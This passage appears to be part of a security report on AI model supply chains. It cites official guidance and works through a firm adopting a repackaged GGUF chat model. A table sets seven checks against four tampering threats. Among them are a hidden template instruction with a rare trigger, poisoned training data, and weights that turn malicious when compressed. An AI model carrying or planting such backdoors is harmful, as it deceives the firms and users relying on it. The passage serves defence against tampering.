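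Reviews take staff time and delay urgent repairs, which is why LiteLLM had loosened its release rules in the week of the October attack. No one seems to have measured how much tampering two-person approval prevents at AI companies.

Governments recommend several of these measures, based on expert judgement rather than measured effects. NIST's 2024 guide *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* suggests hashes, signatures and approval by several people to protect weights. The US agencies NSA and CISA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* the same year with partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It advises inspecting imported models in a separate secure zone before use and keeping models, parameters and configurations under version control.

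### Adopting a repackaged GGUF model

Suppose a firm wants to run an open chat model on its own computers, and a well-known volunteer offers it as a GGUF file. Four things could go wrong:

- An impostor publishes altered weights under a name close to the volunteer's.
- A thief steals the volunteer's hub password and replaces the weights in the genuine repository.
- The volunteer adds a hidden instruction to the template, with a rare trigger.
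- One of the firm's own engineers edits the template after the firm has tested it.

| Check, in order | Look-alike | Hijacked release | Altered template | Insider's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the repository through a link the firm already trusts | Caught | Missed: the name is genuine | Missed | Not yet made |
| 2. Record the file's version and hash | Missed | Caught only if the firm recorded them before the theft | Missed | Not yet made |
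| 3. Wait a week and look for warnings | Caught if someone reports it | Caught if someone notices | Probably missed | Not yet made |
| 4. Check the signature and the signer | Caught if the firm knows whom to expect | Caught if the thief lacks the key | Missed: the volunteer signs it | Not yet made |
| 5. Compare the template, tokenizer and settings with the maker's | Missed: only the weights differ | Missed, for the same reason | Caught | Not yet made |
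| 6. Test in isolation, with the tools the model will have in service | Caught only if the fault appears | Caught only if the fault appears | Probably missed | Not yet made |
| 7. Require two approvals, and compare all files with the approved copy at every start | Missed | Missed, if the approved file was already bad | Missed, if the approved file was already bad | Caught, unless the engineer controls the approval or the copy |

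Step 4 will often be impossible because few GGUF files are signed. Even when a file is signed, the signature identifies only the repackager and doesn't show that the file came from the maker's weights, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

To establish that, the firm would have to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. This is now usually possible with ordinary software. In regular tests of Debian, a version of Linux, independent builders can reproduce over 96% of the packages. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed for a rebuild. All of them left out details of the computer and software that made the file.

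These details matter because different compilers and processors can round the same calculation differently. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher. Only one matched when they used the information on the model pages. After they supplied the precision used for each part of the model and turned off a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven matched on a standard PC processor. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the firm knows exactly how the volunteer made the file. A match wouldn't show that the template is unaltered, because the researchers compared only the weights.

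The firm can avoid most of this by converting the maker's weights and template to a GGUF file itself. Liu and Tsai found public full-precision weights for the declared original model in 148 of the 198 repositories. The method would work for fewer than 148, because some repositories contain a modified model and name only its parent. The firm would need to download larger files and have someone who can use the conversion software, but it would no longer have to trust the volunteer, rely on the volunteer's password being secure, or risk being fooled by a similar-looking name.

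The firm would still have to trust the maker. If an outsider had poisoned the training data, or the maker had built weights that turn malicious when compressed, the firm's own compressed file would have the problem too. Testing that file might reveal it, but only if the test happened to trigger the malicious behaviour.
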